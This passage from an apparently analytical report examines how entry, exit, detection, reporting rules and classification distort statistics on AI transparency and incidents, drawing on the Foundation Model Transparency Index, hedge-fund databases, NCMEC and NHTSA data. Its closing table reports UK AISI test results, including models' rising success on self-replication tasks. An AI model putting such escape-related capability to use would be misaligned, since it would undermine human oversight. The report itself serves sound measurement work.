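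The reference level affects the result here too. The Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan method compares 2025's entrants with the higher 2024 mean, so the continuing firms' part shrinks to 4.4 points and the entrants' part grows to 11.2.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own announcement, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40. It also mentioned that the criteria had changed and that all four new companies placed in the bottom half. But anyone who took the two averages to describe a typical company would overstate the fall nearly threefold. In the paper, Wan and colleagues list the changes in companies, indicators and reporting methods as possible causes of the drop, then look separately at the nine companies in both rounds.

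The direction of the headline was still right, because the continuing firms' scores did fall overall. The change in which firms were scored made the decline larger. With AI risk statistics, the usual danger is that such a change will hide a deterioration. If the four entrants had averaged 77.5 instead of 21.5, the overall mean would have stayed at 57.9 (own arithmetic), even though seven of the nine continuing firms had lost points. An average that high for newcomers is plausible, since IBM scored 95 and Writer 72 in the same round.

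### What the nine-company average conceals

Comparing only continuing firms removes the effect of entry and exit, but the result is still an average of gains and losses. Seven companies' scores fell by a total of 102 points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16, offsetting almost half of that loss. The average change is −6.1 points across all nine companies but −10.8 without IBM (own arithmetic). The gap between IBM and Meta grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 a year later.

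IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses and are not among the developers of the most capable models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI, are a more relevant group for readers interested in the leading developers. Five of them are in both rounds: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five lost points, and their average fell by 11.2 points, from 49.6 to 38.4 (own arithmetic). Meta and OpenAI account for most of that drop, so this average should be read with the same caution.

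The index measures disclosure, and a company can become more secretive without its models becoming more dangerous, so its scores serve here only to test the arithmetic. The 6.1-point fall also doesn't measure a change in conduct alone, because the index itself changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of older ones, and only 9 were the same as before. The researchers also deliberately made the criteria stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. Under the new rules, it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have in the final stages of development. A company could therefore lose points even if it disclosed exactly as much as in 2024.

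Some of the fall does come from developers changing what they did. AI21 Labs revealed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Mistral's main model changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one. These examples compare the same company in both years, but we can't tell from them how many of the 6.1 points would have remained if the researchers had kept the old indicators.

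The stricter indicators affect only the first term of the split, because the second term compares entrants with continuing firms under the 2025 rules and the third compares leavers with continuing firms under the 2024 rules. This is another advantage of giving each group its own reference level. Under the older method, the entrants' term would have included some of the effect of the stricter indicators.

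The entrants' part is also uncertain, because their low scores may come partly from how their reports were prepared. None of the four entrants prepared its own report, so the researchers compiled them from public sources. Companies that prepare reports often reveal things that were not public before, and in 2025 the reports written by the researchers scored about half as high as those written by companies. The continuing firms averaged 49.2 and the entrants 21.5, while Anthropic and Mistral, the two continuing firms that didn't prepare reports in 2025, averaged 32 (own arithmetic). This suggests that the method matters, but two companies are too few to settle the question.

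Wan and colleagues made a rough check with six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as whether a company has released its model's weights, which the researchers could not have missed. Companies that prepared reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, while the others averaged 3.5. Companies that don't take part therefore seem to be somewhat less open even on these indicators, but the gap is much narrower than the gap in total scores.

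### The earlier rise

Between 2023 and 2024, developers joining and leaving had little effect on the mean. It rose by 21 points, from 37 for ten developers to 58 for 14, which is close to the average gain of 19 points among the eight continuing firms. The six entrants averaged 57.5, about a point below the continuing firms, so their arrival lowered the mean by 0.3. The departure of Cohere and Inflection raised it by a little over 2 points (own arithmetic).

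Both rounds used the same indicators but collected information differently. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, and in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Bommasani and colleagues found that new disclosures made during this process added 14.2 points to the 2024 mean. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 points with the same model, Jurassic-2, in both rounds. OpenAI, also scored on the same model as before, gained one point. The new disclosures did give the public more information, but a company's 2023 score, assigned without asking it for anything, and its 2024 score, assigned after months of correspondence, don't measure quite the same thing.

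From 2023 to 2025, the mean score of all participating companies rose from 37 to 40.7, while the mean of the six that took part in all three rounds rose from 35.8 to 43.0 (own arithmetic). By either measure, transparency seems to have improved slightly. Yet Meta and OpenAI, first and second among the six in 2023, came last and second-last in 2025. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, more than offsetting Meta's loss of 23 and OpenAI's of 13.

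The 2025 round is the latest on the project's web page. The paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reports that same round.

### Who joins and who leaves?

Firms joining and leaving at random would add noise to a pooled figure but wouldn't push it in a predictable direction. In the index, neither joining nor leaving was random. The researchers approached 19 companies for the 2024 round, and 14 (74%) agreed to submit reports. For 2025 they approached 23, and 7 (30%) agreed. The lists of companies differed, which may account for part of the drop, but participation also fell among companies that had taken part before. All seven that agreed had submitted reports in 2024, so the 2025 round gained no companies.

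Microsoft declined to take part in 2025 and Stability AI did not reply, although both had submitted reports the year before. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to other businesses, but the three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all do the same. The researchers also dropped some developers in 2025 by excluding those that were non-commercial or had released no foundation model that year.

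All six firms that joined in 2024 had volunteered, and they scored almost the same as the continuing firms. The four that joined in 2025 had not submitted reports, but the researchers included them because of their importance to the industry. They scored less than half as much as the continuing firms. This contrast is what one would expect if firms that would score poorly don't volunteer, but it doesn't prove that volunteers are more open, because the indicators and ways of gathering information also differed.

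The seven companies that volunteered reports in 2025 averaged 54.1, compared with the previous year's mean of 57.9. If the researchers had continued to score only companies that submitted reports, we estimate that the index's mean would have fallen by 3.8 points instead of 17.2 (own arithmetic). Leaving out the companies that stopped reporting or never started would therefore have removed most of the decline.

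A *matched comparison*, which keeps only firms that reported in both years, would not have solved this problem. The average for the seven volunteers fell by 1.9 points, from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025. The researchers found a fall of 6.1 points for continuing firms because they also scored Anthropic and Mistral, which no longer prepared reports. Those two lost 21 points on average, nearly all of it at Mistral. Some of Mistral's loss may come from the missing report, but in general a matched comparison cannot show how firms fare after they leave, and it will be too favourable if they leave because they expect bad results.

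For AI incidents, the direction of the bias is harder to predict. A developer has a reason to quit a voluntary scheme when its agents begin to cause trouble, and to join one after a good year. But a company might also join after a public accident to win back trust, or leave because it has stopped building large models and has nothing left to report. Under a compulsory law such as California's SB 53, companies cannot simply opt out, but the law covers only those above a threshold of computing power, which is also related to risk.

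### Evidence from hedge funds

Hedge funds offer a better test of selective reporting, because researchers have been able to observe them before they started reporting and after they stopped. These lightly regulated investment funds serve institutions and wealthy people. Many voluntarily report their returns to commercial databases, mainly to attract investors, and can start or stop when they like.

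In the United States, investment companies with more than $100 million in listed shares and similar securities must disclose their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, whether or not they report to a hedge fund database. Agarwal, Fos and Jiang (2013), in *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings*, used these filings to estimate what hedge funds earned while they were not reporting to a database.

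They identified 1,199 hedge fund companies among 5,188 institutions that had filed between 1980 and 2008, and found 645 of them by name across five commercial databases. They dropped 279 of the 645, either because the returns implied by the filings moved in the opposite direction to the returns in the databases or because the two sets of data did not overlap in time. That left 366 companies that reported voluntarily to the databases and 554 that did not. They calculated each company's monthly returns by assuming it held the shares in its latest quarterly filing.

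Funds tended to start reporting after a run of good results, which did not last. According to the December 2010 draft of the study, returns relative to the market were 0.73 percentage points a month lower after a fund began reporting than before. Returns were also 0.24 points a month lower after a fund stopped reporting, and investors put in less new money or withdrew more.

However, these two effects worked against each other, because the databases missed both the good months before funds joined and the bad months after they left. Companies that did not report had only slightly higher returns than those that did. Agarwal and colleagues took this as good news for research on average hedge fund performance, as long as it uses many databases. Selective entry and exit therefore need not distort the level of a pooled figure much, even when firms time them carefully.

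Trends are more easily distorted, because the two effects cancel only if joining and leaving stay in balance. A growing scheme takes in many firms when their results are at their best, and a shrinking one loses firms just before their results get worse. If AI developers behaved like the funds, an entrant's incident rate would be unusually low in its first round and tend to rise in the next. By then the entrant would be a continuing firm, so the formula would count the rise as a deterioration within firms, although part of it would only be a return to normal.

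The comparison has limits. The filings cover only shares that the funds owned at the end of each quarter, leaving out bets on falling prices and anything bought and sold within the quarter. Among companies that reported, the average correlation between estimated and reported returns was 0.54, so the estimates are fairly rough. Funds also have a commercial reason to report, which AI developers mostly lack because few customers choose an AI system based on its developer's incident rate.

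Agarwal and colleagues could follow funds that left the databases only because a separate law required those funds to keep filing. A voluntary AI reporting scheme would need a similar source of data on developers that leave. Compulsory incident reports to a state could provide this, if an official with access to both sets of records checked whether developers that left the voluntary scheme went on to have more incidents. But current state laws define reportable incidents so narrowly that there may be too few for this check to find anything.

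## What happens when developers change what they detect, count or report?

A matched comparison keeps the same developers in both rounds, but they can still change what they report. Suppose they have 100 incidents in the first round and report 60% of them, then have 150 in the second and report 36%. The published count falls from 60 to 54, a 10% drop, even though incidents rose by 50%.

The *reporting share* is the fraction of incidents that occurred which a developer both detects and reports. With I for the number of incidents and q for the reporting share, the reported count N is:

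N = I × q

The change from 60 to 54 splits in the same way as a change in a pooled rate (own arithmetic):

- more incidents, at the old reporting share: (150 − 100) × 0.60 = +30
- a lower reporting share: 150 × (0.36 − 0.60) = −36

Two moderate changes can together cut the share of incidents that developers report from 60% to 36%. If developers detect 80% of incidents and report 75% of what they detect, the reporting share is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. If both figures then drop to 60%, the share falls to 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. Detection can fall because agent use grows faster than the staff and software that monitor it. A developer may also report less of what it detects because its lawyers start to read the definition of an incident more narrowly.

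Dividing by agent-hours removes the effect of growth in use, but the reported rate is still the true rate multiplied by q. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts combine exposure, how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, and how likely people are to notice and report it.

A low reporting share doesn't distort the trend as long as it stays constant, because q cancels out and N′/N equals I′/I. A scheme that catches a fifth of incidents every year greatly undercounts them but gives the right percentage change. If a scheme improves from catching half of all incidents to catching nearly all of them, it gives a more accurate count in the second year but a badly misleading trend.

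### When better monitoring raises the count

If incidents stay at 100 in two successive rounds and the share reported rises from 60% to 90%, the count rises from 60 to 90. The count can rise even when safety improves. If incidents fell by a fifth to 80 while the share reported rose to 90%, the publisher would count 72, a fifth more than in the first round.

AI developers are likely to produce increases of this kind. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it planned to extend its monitoring to all workloads connected to tools, the software through which a model can act on other systems. Wider monitoring should uncover incidents that the company would otherwise have missed, so its count could rise even if its agents behave as before. Fuller reporting of known incidents would have the same effect. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI made 27 incidents public but disclosed more than 80 to investigators.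 If that is right and both figures cover the same kind of event, full public disclosure would have tripled OpenAI's count.

If wider monitoring causes an increase in reported incidents, the increase should begin when the new monitoring does and come mainly from activity that nobody watched before. Minor incidents should increase more than serious ones, because a developer usually hears of a serious breach anyway, if only from the victim. The fraction of incidents first noticed by outsiders should fall. If serious incidents and those found by outsiders rise as fast as the rest, better monitoring is a poor explanation. A single pooled count shows none of this, so the publisher would have to break it down by severity and by who found the incident.

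### Amazon's million reports

US law requires online companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies and the public made 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of those contained information anyone could act on.

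These reports came from Amazon's scan of training data. The company checks images and videos from the public web before it trains models on them, and reports apparent abuse material. Its transparency report for 2025 lists 1,098,047 reports from this scan. Human reviewers later found that 99.60% were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671.

The formula N = I × q cannot describe such a case, because it assumes that every report concerns a real incident. With F for the number of false reports, it becomes:

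N = I × q + F

For Amazon's scan, I × q was 4,376 and F was more than a million. The company says it has since substantially reduced false positives in its detection. The number of AI-related reports could therefore fall by up to a million in 2026, even if abuse involving AI grows.

Reports still increased when Amazon's are excluded. Subtracting Amazon's reports from the 2025 total leaves about 400,000, while the categories that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives for the remainder add up to about 330,000. The rise from 67,000 in 2024 is therefore five- or sixfold instead of 22-fold (own arithmetic). But this comparison excludes Amazon only from 2025. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. If all of them carried the AI label, reports from everyone else rose from about 36,000 to between 330,000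 and 400,000, or nine- to elevenfold. Changes in detection may explain much of that rise, and NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved in more than 133,000 of the reports.

The public misread NCMEC's count of AI-related reports for months. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 such reports in half a year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied NCMEC's hotline, pointed out in January 2026 that its form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it for AI-generated images, text prompts and material found in training data. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. Readers had known that Amazon was responsible for most of the increase, but they could not interpret it without knowing what Amazon was counting.

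The effect of Amazon's scan is obvious in its own figures, which rose from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. In a total for all companies, the same increase could have come from one new scanning programme or from a change across the industry.

NCMEC can measure part of the reporting gap because its staff examine the files that companies send. Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies had labelled just over 11,000, about 7% as many (own arithmetic), although the reporting form had offered that option since October 2023. Neither figure includes files that the companies never detected.

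A second observer who searches independently can help estimate how many incidents a developer misses. Suppose a developer finds 60 incidents and outside researchers find 50, of which 30 are also on the developer's list. The developer found 60% of the incidents the researchers found. If it found the same fraction of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease a register misses. It fails if the two searches are not independent. Conspicuous incidents are easy for both sides to find, so the estimated total will often be too low.

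### New duties to report

Changes in the law can affect a count as much as changes in detection. The REPORT Act of 2024 required online companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the CyberTipline, where they already had to report abuse images. Companies made 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the new law. NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the act and considers the 2025 figure more realistic.

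If the amount of trafficking was the same in 2023 and 2025, and each 2025 report concerned a separate, genuine case, there were at least 105,877 cases in each year. Companies would then have reported at most 8% of the 2023 cases (own arithmetic). The true percentage is unknown because trafficking may have increased and some reports may overlap, but the 2023 figure clearly did not indicate the scale of the problem.

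A change of definition normally causes a jump in the affected category around the date the new rule takes effect, while other categories continue as before. The change is easiest to recognise when the publisher states the date and applies both definitions for one round. Without this overlap, the old and new figures are hard to combine into one series, as with the indicators that the Foundation Model Transparency Index replaced in 2025.

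Many companies also tend to report more thoroughly over time, even when the rules don't change. NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports in 2025 about violent groups that push children to harm themselves or others, over 125% more than the year before. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes this rise largely to better reporting by the industry. Such gradual improvement doesn't cause a sudden jump in the data, so it is harder to distinguish from a real trend.

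### The 2025 change in US crash reporting

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and "Level 2" systems. Automated driving systems are designed to do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 systems steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver must pay attention throughout.

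NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes are reportable from 16 June 2025. A minor crash of an automated vehicle is now reportable only if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. A crash involving a Level 2 system is no longer reportable just because a vehicle had to be towed away. It is reportable only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

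NHTSA wanted to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one. According to earlier research summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), most crashes in early Californian test reports were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, usually while the automated vehicle was stopped or nearly stopped.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety estimated the new rule's effect on Level 2 crash reports by applying it to old data, according to *Tesla won't have to report as many Level 2 crashes* (Hawkins, 2025) in The Verge. By the group's count, Tesla had reported 2,030 of the 2,359 Level 2 crashes reported since July 2021, and 240 of Tesla's would no longer have qualified. Tesla's count would therefore have been 12% lower under the new rule. A 13% rise in its crashes, with the same mix of severity, would have offset that drop and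 left the count unchanged (own arithmetic).

Level 2 reports appear to have increased despite the narrower rule. The earlier total averages roughly 620 crashes a year. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates 3,704 reports a year and describes this as consistent with what the agency has received under the revised rules. That is about six times as many (own arithmetic), although reports and crashes are slightly different units and the earlier crashes were probably not spread evenly over the years. NHTSA's estimate also allows for the growing use of Level 2 systems. The narrower rule made the rise look smaller, but it was far too small a change to hide it.

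A higher severity threshold is recognizable in the data because the mildest incidents disappear from every company's figures at once, while the count of serious ones continues as before. The remaining incidents are therefore more severe on average. If 12 of 100 crashes cause an injury and a new rule exempts 40 harmless ones, the proportion with an injury rises from 12% to 20% (own arithmetic), even though the crashes themselves haven't changed. An analyst can repair the trend by applying the higher threshold to both periods, as the advocacy group did. This doesn't work when a rule becomes broader, because nobody collected the additional cases in the earlier period.

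If a severity threshold depends on what companies do after an incident, a change in company practice can alter the count even when the rule stays the same. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Fleet operators tow a vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however little damage it has. Counting a crash as serious if it involved at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or any tow gives 1,052 serious crashes. The total is 384 if a tow counts only when it was the other party's vehicle that was towed. A fleet operator that enabled its cars to resume driving after a minor collision could therefore report far fewer serious crashes under the first definition, even if its crashes were just as severe. AI incident rules would have a similar weakness if they used a shutdown or an internal investigation as the sign of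 a serious incident.

Companies also differ in what they can detect. Automated vehicles usually record a crash in detail, but the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may hear of one only if the owner gets in touch. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page therefore warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes because it knows of more. Tesla's 86% share of Level 2 reports doesn't measure its share of crashes or how dangerous its system is. A pooled count gives more weight to companies that detect a larger share of their crashes. If those companies grow faster than others, the share of all crashes that get reported rises even though no company has changed its methods.

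Companies can also differ in how they label reports. One might count crashes of driverless vehicles by selecting reports that list the driver as "None". Jang shows that Waymo enters "None", whereas Cruise, another company, entered a remote driver. The "None" rule selects 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's, so a trend based on it would almost entirely reflect Waymo rather than the industry. Adding vehicles with a remote operator raises the count to 576, of which Waymo accounts for 79%.

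NHTSA calls its reporting scheme an early-warning mechanism for safety defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. Companies do not have to report mileage, so calculating crash rates requires data from other sources. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing systems. NHTSA did, however, keep the rule that a system must have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash, partly because changing it might make earlier and later reports hard to compare.

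### Duplicates and delays

A count of reports also depends on how many reports each incident generates. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. During 2024, NCMEC allowed large platforms to "bundle" reports about the same viral image or video. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report Says About Child Safety* puts the number of separate incidents in 2024 at 29.2 million, which is 19% below the 2023 report count. Bundling therefore explains more than half of the drop (own arithmetic). NCMEC (2025) attributes the rest partly to platforms that submitted fewer reports and to end-to-end encryption, which can prevent a platform from seeing what its users send. NCMEC does not believe the crimes became rarer.

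Crash reports also contain many duplicates, because the maker of an automated vehicle and its operator could both have to report the same crash. After discarding superseded versions and some irrelevant cases, Jang had 3,031 filings describing 2,668 distinct crashes. The 2025 order generally requires only one company to report each crash, so filings could fall by about 12% even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

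When developers merge reports, the number of reports per incident falls and the number of files or users per report often rises. Readers can see either change only if the publisher gives each incident its own identifier, as NHTSA does.

Delayed reporting mainly lowers the count for the most recent period. Suppose developers have 100 incidents in one year and 120 in the next. They report 60% of each year's incidents before that year's figures are first published, and the rest during the following year. The second year's figure is 72 when first published, but the first year's has by then risen to 100, so incidents seem to have dropped by 28%. Comparing the first published figures for both years, 60 and 72, gives the correct rise of 20% (own arithmetic).

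Delays make the figure for the most recent period grow in later editions. To see this growth, readers need both the original and revised figures, with each incident counted under the date it happened. California's yearly report will instead count incidents by the date they are reviewed, so a backlog would not show up this way.

Late information can also change an incident's recorded severity. A company may know within minutes that an airbag has opened but learn weeks later that a passenger was hurt. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of their initial Level 2 reports and 4% of those on automated vehicles. Under the 2025 order, companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. Before that change, a missing monthly report was a sign of a problem with a company's reporting. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes, may not yet have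 heard of them, or may have failed to report them.

### Counts drawn from the news

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect incidents mainly from press reports. The share of incidents they record therefore depends on what journalists cover, and seems not to depend on developers' own reporting. According to Mengesha and colleagues, such databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Slow or widespread harms are less likely to appear.

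A count of entries will therefore rise when editors become more interested in AI. It may also change because the entries are of different kinds. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and to estimate how many cases each entry covered.

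| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated number of cases | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The rise is threefold, sixfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on the row. Half of the 2025 entries did not describe an individual case. Three concerned safety tests that had drawn harmful answers from chatbots, and three were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company can thus add thousands of cases to a year's total by publishing a figure about its own service, and adds none if it publishes nothing.

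The developer behind an incident is also often unknown. A newspaper that reports on a scam with a cloned voice may be unable to find out whose model produced the voice. Such an incident counts towards the total but not towards any developer's figure, so analysts can't use it to check whether a change in the total comes from the leading firms.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest using these databases mainly to set a lower limit on the number of cases, since the true number can't be smaller than the number of genuine cases on record. They estimate harm and exposure separately for each period and compare how fast the two grow. If a plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100 and no better evidence exists, they give no estimate. This prevents analysts from reading sparse data as evidence that little harm has occurred. The method is most convincing where the sources' biases stay the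 same between periods. Press interest in chatbots and suicide changed because several deaths and lawsuits received wide coverage between 2024 and 2026.

### Moving firms between tiers

A publisher might try to avoid composition effects by reporting separate averages for frontier developers and for the rest. This creates a new problem whenever a firm moves between groups. The next table shows incidents per million agent-hours at six firms. The only change between rounds is that the publisher moves the firm with a rate of 8 into the frontier group.

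| Own arithmetic | Firms in round 1 | Average | Firms in round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier tier | 12, 16 | 14 | 8, 12, 16 | 12 |
| Lower tier | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| All firms | all six | 8 | all six | 8 |

Both tiers appear to improve, although no firm's rate has changed. This happens whenever a firm moving up has a rate above the average of the tier it leaves and below the average of the tier it joins. Here, the firm's rate of 8 lies between the tier averages of 5 and 14. If the firm later moved back down, both averages would rise again.

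The effect can hide a substantial deterioration. If the two original frontier firms had gone from 12 and 16 to 15 and 19, the frontier average would still have been (8 + 15 + 19) / 3 = 14. A reader who sensibly ignored the overall average and looked only at the frontier average would have missed the 3-point rise at both firms.

Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells gave it that name in a 1985 study of lung cancer. Patients first treated in 1977 had better six-month survival at each of the three main stages than patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. New scanning methods had begun to reveal small secondary tumours that doctors would previously have missed, so some patients who would once have been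 classed as early-stage were now classed as later-stage. They were sicker than the other early-stage patients but healthier than the other later-stage patients, so reclassifying them raised the survival rate in both groups. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which the new scans could not alter, survival in the two periods was similar.

AI developers could easily meet the condition for this effect. A firm usually joins the frontier because its models have become more capable. If incidents increase with capability, the newcomer will tend to have a higher incident rate than the firms it leaves behind and a lower one than the established leaders. Firms can also change legal category without any change in their models. California's category of "large" frontier developers, for example, depends on revenue.

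Incidents can move between categories, as firms can. NHTSA found that companies had filed some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and is working with them to correct the records. If the reclassified crashes are milder than one group's average but more serious than the other's, average severity will shift in the same direction in both groups.

The sign of this effect is that the tiers change size and both tier averages move while the overall average stays the same. The publisher can remove the effect by keeping every firm in its first-round tier for the comparison, just as Feinstein and colleagues grouped both sets of patients by an unchanged standard.

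## Which statistics would show rising risk at the frontier?

Keeping firms in fixed tiers makes a frontier average comparable between rounds. A publisher could instead give the median, the highest value, or the chance that something goes wrong at at least one of the firms. These figures can move in opposite directions on the same data.

Suppose three firms have yearly chances of a severe incident of 1%, 1% and 4%. In the next round, the third firm's chance doubles to 8%, the other two stay the same, and five new firms join with chances of 0.5% each.

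| Statistic (own arithmetic) | First round | Second round | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0% | 1.6% | down |
| Median | 1% | 0.5% | down |
| 75th percentile | 4% | 1% | down |
| 90th percentile | 4% | 8% | up |
| Maximum | 4% | 8% | up |
| Number of firms above 3% | 1 | 1 | flat |
| Share of firms above 3% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 8 | down |
| Chance of at least one incident | 5.9% | 12.1% | up |

The safe entrants pull down the mean, as in the earlier examples. The median doesn't show the rising risk either, because it doesn't depend on how high the values above the middle are. If the third firm had reached 50%, the median would still be 0.5%.

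Upper percentiles work badly as a compromise between the median and the maximum when there are so few firms. In the table, the 90th percentile is the lowest value that at least 90% of firms do not exceed, which is always the maximum when there are fewer than ten firms. Many spreadsheets instead interpolate between neighbouring values, which makes the 90th percentile fall from 3.4% to 3.1% (own arithmetic). Whether the statistic rises or falls therefore depends on a convention that few readers would think to check.

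The count of firms above 3% doesn't show the third firm's rise, just as the count above 5 didn't show A's in the report's first example. A 5% threshold would have shown it, but a publisher has to choose the threshold before knowing where the next rise will occur.

### The chance of at least one incident

A government preparing for a severe incident may care less about the typical firm than about whether an incident happens anywhere. If pᵢ is firm i's chance of an incident, its chance of avoiding one is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these together gives the chance that every firm avoids one, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one incident:

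P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

In the example:

- first round: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.96 = 5.9%
- second round: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.995⁵ = 12.1%

The multiplication assumes that incidents are independent, meaning that an incident at one firm doesn't change the chance of an incident at another. This is doubtful for AI developers. If several firms rely on the same cloud provider or open-source software, one flaw could cause incidents at all of them in the same year. An accident at one firm could also lead the others to take more care.

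Whatever the correlation, P is at least the riskiest firm's own chance and at most the sum of all the firms' chances. It reaches that sum only if no two firms ever have an incident in the same year. P is therefore between 4% and 6% in the first round and between 8% and 12.5% in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so P rose even if the independence assumption is wrong.

Correlation matters more for how incidents cluster. It can lower the chance of any incident in a given year while raising the chance that every firm has one. In the most strongly correlated version of the second round, the other firms have incidents only in years when the third firm does. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then 8%, compared with 12.1% if the firms were independent. But all eight firms have an incident in one year out of 200, which would practically never happen with independent firms. The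 expected number of incidents is 0.125 a year in both cases.

P also has a weakness as a measure of frontier risk, because it rises whenever a firm joins, however safe that firm is. If the third firm had stayed at 4%, the five entrants alone would have raised P from 5.9% to 8.2%. If the third firm had gone to 8% and no firms had entered, P would have been 9.8% (own arithmetic). Some entrants may also have been operating before they started reporting, in which case P rises even though the world has become no more dangerous.

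Readers can recover much of this from a published mean if they also know the number of firms. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of incidents, which rises from 3 × 2.0% = 6% to 8 × 1.56% = 12.5%, or from 6 to 12.5 incidents per century. If incidents are independent, P lies between 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ and the expected number of incidents, where m is the mean and n is the number of firms. For the second round, that is between 11.8% and 12.5% (own arithmetic). A fall in the mean is therefore much less misleading when the publisher states how many firms the mean covers.

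Estimating the probabilities pᵢ is harder. A firm with a 4% yearly chance of a severe incident has a 66% chance of having none in ten years, and a firm with an 8% yearly chance still has a 43% chance (own arithmetic). Analysts can't tell two such firms apart from incident records within any useful time, so the probabilities have to come from expert judgement or tests of the models themselves.

### Why the maximum is not a complete answer

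Unlike the mean, the maximum in the example doubles when the third firm's risk doubles, and the safe entrants have no effect on it. But a maximum also tends to rise simply because more firms contribute.

The highest risk score in a pool can rise between rounds just because more firms took part. Suppose firms' scores are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expected value of the highest of n scores is then n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three firms and 0.89 for eight. Real risk scores won't be uniformly distributed, but adding a firm can never lower the maximum.

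A maximum also rests on a single measurement, which is often inflated by luck. If every model has exactly a 50% chance of completing a task and gets ten attempts, the average score will be 50% for a single model, 63% for the best of three, 72% for the best of eight, and 81% for the best of 30 (own arithmetic). The publisher would then report a "best" model well above 50%, even though all the models are equally good at the task. Averaging over many tasks reduces this overestimate, and so does retesting the top scorer and using only the new result.

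Finally, everyone in the industry may be able to guess which firm reported the maximum, giving that firm a reason to object to publication.

### How the UK's AI Security Institute summarised its tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to choose between such statistics when it first published trends from its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 AI systems. The government released the report on 18 December 2025, according to the official factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025). AISI aggregated the results, left models and companies unlabelled, and said it did not intend to compare specific developers. The report's charts include "best-so-far" lines, which step up whenever a model beats the highest earlier score.

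The main findings use several different statistics:

| Finding | Type of figure |
|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% | Maximum: best model so far |
| A model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time in 2025 | Maximum: any model |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40% | Maximum: most advanced models |
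| Success on self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% | Maximum: top model in early 2023, top two in 2025 |
| Larger models are more persuasive | Trend across models, using average effects on people |
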